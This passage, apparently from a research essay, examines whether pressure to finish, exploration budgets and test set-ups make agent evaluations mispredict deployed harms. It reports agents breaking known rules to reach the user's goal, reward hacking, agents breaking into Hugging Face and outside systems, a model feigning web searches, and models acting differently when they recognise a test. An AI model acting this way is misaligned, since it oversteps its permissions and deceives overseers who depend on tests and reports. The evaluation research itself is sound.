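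Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Unfinished-Bench* whether pressure to finish makes agents break rules more often. They gave 12 open models office tasks that the models could complete only by breaking a rule, such as by making a payment that still lacked a signature. The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document. In half the runs, the prompt told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and the software sent it back to work if it stopped early. The table shows the average share of runs with a violation.

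| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure broke the document's rule, the rule had already appeared in front of them in 98.3 percent of cases. In a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before acting 89 percent of the time. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for going ahead. Better exploration would prevent few of these violations, because the agents already had the information they needed.

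The averages also don't show how much the models differed. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke it in 89.7 percent.

### Whether exploration is the cause

These results support a rival explanation, that the agent is driven to score well or finish its task and explores only to do so. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend) among its lessons and warns that persistence "can amplify misalignment". According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found that the models cheated, apparently because they believed some tasks were impossible.

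In a more direct test, Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty. In replays that started just after the target machine disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its exercise before it broke into an outside system, but the abort command didn't work. Both cases suggest that the models kept searching partly because they had no acceptable way to stop.

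Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. This result is good evidence that training on flawed rewards can lead to such attacks. It doesn't show whether the training made the model search more widely, made it more willing to use what it found, or both.

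The drive for a high score doesn't easily explain why the OpenAI agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, or why some risked their own runs for the group. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That training may explain their behavior without any general tendency to explore.

To separate the explanations, it helps to split the chance that an agent oversteps into two parts:

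$$P(\text{oversteps}) = P(\text{finds a forbidden route}) \times P(\text{uses it} \mid \text{finds it})$$

Suppose one agent finds a forbidden route in 80 percent of runs and uses it in 10 percent of those, while another finds it in 10 percent of runs and uses it in 80 percent of those. Both use the route in 8 percent of runs, but they need different remedies. With a much larger budget, the second agent might find the route in nearly every run, and its overall rate of use could then rise towards 80 percent. The first agent's rate could rise only to about 10 percent.

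Wider exploration mainly raises the chance that an agent finds the forbidden route. A stronger drive to succeed may raise both the chance of finding it and the chance of using it, since an agent determined to get a good score will probably also search harder. A useful experiment would put the same forbidden route into solvable and impossible versions of a task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates impossible versions by removing the tools that every successful run had used. Experimenters could then vary the agent's reason to succeed, for example by removing the score or letting the agent quit without penalty, and record separately how often it found the route and how often it used it.

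If agents overstep because they are trying to score well, removing the score should greatly reduce the use of the forbidden route, even among agents that find it. If exploration causes harm by itself, agents trained to explore more should overstep more often even without a score. *Unfinished-Bench* can't separate these explanations, because its pressure to finish also increased the amount of work, raising the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41.

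### What incidents can't show about frequency

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In Anthropic's later simulation of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

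Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use. Most of the 141,006 runs probably didn't combine an open internet connection with a task that had no permitted solution. The simulation combined these conditions on purpose, and an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. The models were also right when they concluded that they were in a simulation. To estimate a rate for ordinary use, researchers would need to know how often agents meet similar conditions in it, and Anthropic says it doesn't know.

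Collections of incidents have a similar limitation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that agents acted beyond what the user requested or intended in 91 of 261 cases involving more autonomous systems. These cases are all reported failures and don't include the times when agents worked without trouble.

Incident reports are also likely to miss many failures caused by too little exploration. A company that discovers a break-in has a reason to investigate and publish what happened. But when an agent settles on its first idea and delivers a mediocre analysis, the customer may never learn that a better one was possible.

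## When test behaviour predicts deployed behaviour

Incident reports can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, so developers rely on tests to estimate it before release. The experiments on exploration suggest an argument against trusting those tests:

1. How far an agent explores depends on its budget, its scaffold, the number of runs and the wording of its instructions.
2. Tests differ from deployment in these respects.
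3. Agents reach some capabilities and some harms only by exploring.
4. Tests therefore misjudge those capabilities and harms.

### How the set-up affects exploration

Scores on some benchmarks depend heavily on the budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. These are the average gains in percentage points:

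| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
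| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

In the last column, a run counts as successful if any of its answers was good enough, which overstates the benefit to a user who can't tell which answers are good enough.

The best objection to the first premise is that larger budgets brought only tiny gains on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. JafariRaviz and colleagues also found that extra queries helped models only a little in search tasks with traps. If an agent settles on an approach in its first few steps, a longer test may only show more of the same behaviour.

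However, the usual limit on SWE-Bench Pro is already high. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent.

Higher scores don't prove wider exploration either, since an agent can spend its extra tokens carrying out its first plan. The planted solutions are more direct evidence. gpt-oss-120b used them more often when it had a more exploratory prompt, more reasoning or no file editor. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that Devstral 2 solved 63.5 percent of tasks in one scaffold and 34.9 percent in another. The evidence for the first premise is therefore good for scaffolds and wording, but mixed for budgets.

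### How people use agents

Most published data on deployed agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session had about four turns and that turns averaged about 10 actions, with some having over 100.

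*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and objected to the agent's output in another 45.7 percent. Anthropic found that new users interrupted about 5 percent of turns and experienced users about 9 percent. Experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users.

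The SWE-chat data include no simple count of retries. The closest figure is the share of agent-written code that ended up in users' saved versions, which was 59 percent. Users deleted most of the rest, and agents rewrote some of it.

In Claude Code, people make about 70 percent of the planning decisions, while most tests leave the agent to work alone. This difference supports the second premise. If the agent sticks to a poor approach, the user can suggest a better one, so a test of the agent alone may underestimate what the two can do together.

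Deployed use is often short, contrary to the usual assumption that agents are tested briefly and then used at length. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the MAP study, which found that 68 percent of 86 deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A long test can therefore give an agent more room to explore than most users do.

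The exceptions still matter, because one turn in a thousand adds up to thousands of turns in a product with millions. Anthropic's session data also leave out non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. These studies hardly cover agents that run unattended, which have the most room to explore.

### What agents reach only by exploring

AISI found that agents solved about 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

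These tasks may require a lot of work rather than a lot of exploration. AISI also found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run was higher for tasks that take people longer, which suggests that much of the token budget goes into necessary steps. Success on DiG-bench depends more clearly on finding things out, because Gemini 3.1 Pro lost most of the games until the researchers told it the rules.

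The third premise covers fewer harms than it might seem to. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. In 38 percent of these, the agent had violated an explicit constraint, which takes no exploration because the agent already has the instruction. In 10 percent, it had gone beyond the request on its own initiative. About 90 percent of the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

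The method can detect only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned, and 20,574 sessions are too few to measure very rare events. The attack on Hugging Face depended on agents finding a shared server that OpenAI hadn't meant them to use. Exploration therefore seems unnecessary for most everyday failures but necessary for some severe ones.

### From different conditions to wrong predictions

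Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption. A test that differs from deployment can still predict deployed behaviour if the differences don't affect that behaviour or if the evaluator can correct for them.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to predict how new models would behave after release. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those after release. When a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for an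 older test built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test software and the live system, not from changes in what users asked.

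These results are good evidence that a test can predict deployment when it copies the conditions of real use, but a single chat reply leaves little room for exploration. To study longer tasks, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs of a coding agent by OpenAI staff and had a language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When this model had access to the project's code and the record of the original run, among other aids, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

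The researchers note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path. An agent that explores more than its predecessor will often take such a path, so the simulation is probably least reliable for the agents whose exploration has changed most.

### Exploring unlike people

An agent can get a fair test even if it explores unlike any person, as long as it explores the same way in the test as in use. For example, an agent that always keeps its first approach will fail at the same kinds of task in both places, and its test score will reflect those failures.

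A test can be less representative when the agent explores like a person. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left. An agent that did the same would explore little in a short test, which would understate its exploration in longer games. GPT-3 did not adjust its exploration in this way, so a short test would have been a better guide to how it explored in longer games.

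Likeness to people does matter when evaluators measure agents against people. AISI, for example, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long they take a person. For the leading models on cybersecurity tasks, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. But one task may take a person two hours because there is a lot to type, and another because the right approach is hard to find. If an agent types faster than people but searches worse, its success on the first task is weak evidence that it will succeed on the second.

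The same problem arises when people predict an agent's behaviour as they would a new employee's. A manager who has watched someone work well for three months can reasonably expect them to keep doing so, partly because most people would notice an unfamiliar file that contains the answer. Agents often ignored such files, so good work on routine tasks is weaker evidence of how an agent will handle something unexpected than it is for a person.

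Simulated users have to resemble people too. *SWE-Journey* (2026) simulates a user who gives a coding assistant a series of tasks and leaves if their confidence in it reaches zero. If this user is more patient than real ones, the assistant gets more chances to try another approach than it would in deployment. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes language models slightly worse at predicting people's choices, which is a reason to check simulated users against records of real ones.

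### How a short test can miss a harmful option

Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of coming across a harmful option, such as a password that would let it into a system it shouldn't touch. If the chance $h$ is the same at every step, the chance of meeting the option at least once in $n$ steps is

$$P = 1 - (1-h)^n$$

An agent that keeps exploring will encounter the option in 0.5 percent of 50-step tests and 39 percent of 5,000-step deployments. If the agent stops exploring after 100 steps, it will encounter the option in only about 1 percent of those deployments. The table adds a third agent, which starts exploring only after 100 steps, when it has run out of obvious approaches.

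| Agent | One 50-step test | At least once in 200 such tests | One 5,000-step deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores throughout | 0.5% | 63% | 39% |
| Stops exploring after 100 steps | 0.5% | 63% | 1% |
| Starts exploring after 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 39% |

Running many short tests helps an evaluator detect the option with the first two agents, but can't show which of the two will be more exposed to it in long use. Short tests of the third agent reveal nothing, however many the evaluator runs.

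For a typical Claude Code session of 40 actions, the formula gives 0.4 percent, so a 50-step test would be about the right length. These figures cover only whether the agent encounters the option. To estimate the rate of harm, the evaluator also needs to know how often the agent uses the option after encountering it.

### What a clean result rules out

If an evaluator runs a test 300 times and sees no harmful act, the true rate may still be well above zero. The highest rate $p$ that is compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

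$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 1 percent. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of runs. Over a million uses, a rate of 1 percent would mean about 10,000 harmful acts. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the evaluator would need about 3 million clean runs.

This calculation assumes that the test runs are like the deployed uses, including in length. If each of the 300 clean runs had 50 steps, there were 15,000 steps in total, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful acts is about 1 in 5,000 per step. A constant rate that high would produce at least one harmful act in 63 percent of 5,000-step deployments. If the rate rises later in a run, 63 percent is too low.

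### Forecasting from near misses

Evaluators can get more out of a small test by measuring how close each prompt came to producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful answer, even if this is very small.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
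3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among the much larger number of prompts expected in deployment.

The highest scores matter because a few prompts can account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and one more has a 1 in 2 chance. Asking each prompt once would produce at least one harmful answer about half the time, compared with about 1 percent of the time without the dangerous prompt.

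When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for spotting a danger, but imprecise. The method also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same source, which contradicts the second premise. If the test ends before the agent can reach a harmful option, there are no near misses to extrapolate from.

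Another approach is to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour so that evaluators can study it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this. In its tests, none of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy of the model on the examples found. The baseline needs real examples, which are hardest to get when the behaviour is very rare.

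### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

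Both experiments asked the models directly, so they don't show how often a model considers the question on its own. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little effect on how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being in a test. A model could also behave worse in a test if it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

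Behaviour can differ between test and deployment because the agent recognises the test, as well as because it explores differently. To separate the two causes, an evaluator could run the same task with a small and a large budget, and with and without obvious signs of a test. If a larger budget leads to more harmful acts whether or not the signs are present, recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the features of its scenarios separately in this way to find out what leads agents to scheme. But GPT-4o simulates its tools, so an agent that explores can find only what GPT-4o makes up.

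A test isn't always invalid when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a task itself may make a model suspicious. If deployment involves the same tasks, the model will be suspicious there too, so the test can still represent its deployed behaviour.

### What evaluators can change

Evaluators already have guidance on budgets and set-ups for capability tests. In its guidelines on elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability), METR (2024) recommends using the best-performing version of the model and scaffold. It distinguishes "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix, from real limits. Premature commitment would count as spurious if one extra line in the prompt prevented it. In an example protocol, METR (2024) also calls for a suitable token budget and number of runs for each task.

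This advice doesn't apply to propensity tests, where the evaluator needs the set-up that customers will use. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped far more often in Claude Code than in OpenHands, so a rate measured in one would be a poor predictor of how often the model would overstep for a customer using the other.

AISI now tests models at several budgets and looks for the point where more tokens stop helping. It notes that too low a budget underestimates the model, while too high a budget wastes money. The same approach would work for harmful options. An evaluator could plot the share of runs that have found the option by each step. In the example above, the curve would level off after 100 steps for the agent that stops exploring and keep rising for the one that doesn't, but only tests longer than 100 steps would show the difference.

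Reporting how much of the environment an agent discovered, alongside its success rate, would help evaluators tell whether it failed because it lacked skill or because it searched too narrowly. Ye and colleagues could calculate the share discovered because their software listed everything there was to find. In a real project, evaluators could plant a few useful items and count how many the agent finds and how many it uses.

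Tests that include impossible tasks and options the agent isn't permitted to use can reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but evaluators have to adjust the results for how often such situations occur in deployment. Suppose an agent oversteps in 10 percent of impossible tasks and 0.1 percent of possible ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, it would overstep about 5 percent of the time. If only one real task in a hundred is impossible, the rate in deployment would be about 0.2 percent.

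Only records of real use can supply that proportion. They can also show whether a forecast was right, if the evaluator commits to the forecast before looking at them. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, although they had updated their forecasting method after the model's release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar approach at the bank Nubank, which screens customer-service agents in simulation and then evaluates them with real customers.

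Outside researchers have less data than developers do. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Developers' data also has gaps. Anthropic can't reliably link the separate requests that customers' own agents send to its models, so it can't measure how long those agents' runs lasted or whether they tried a second approach.
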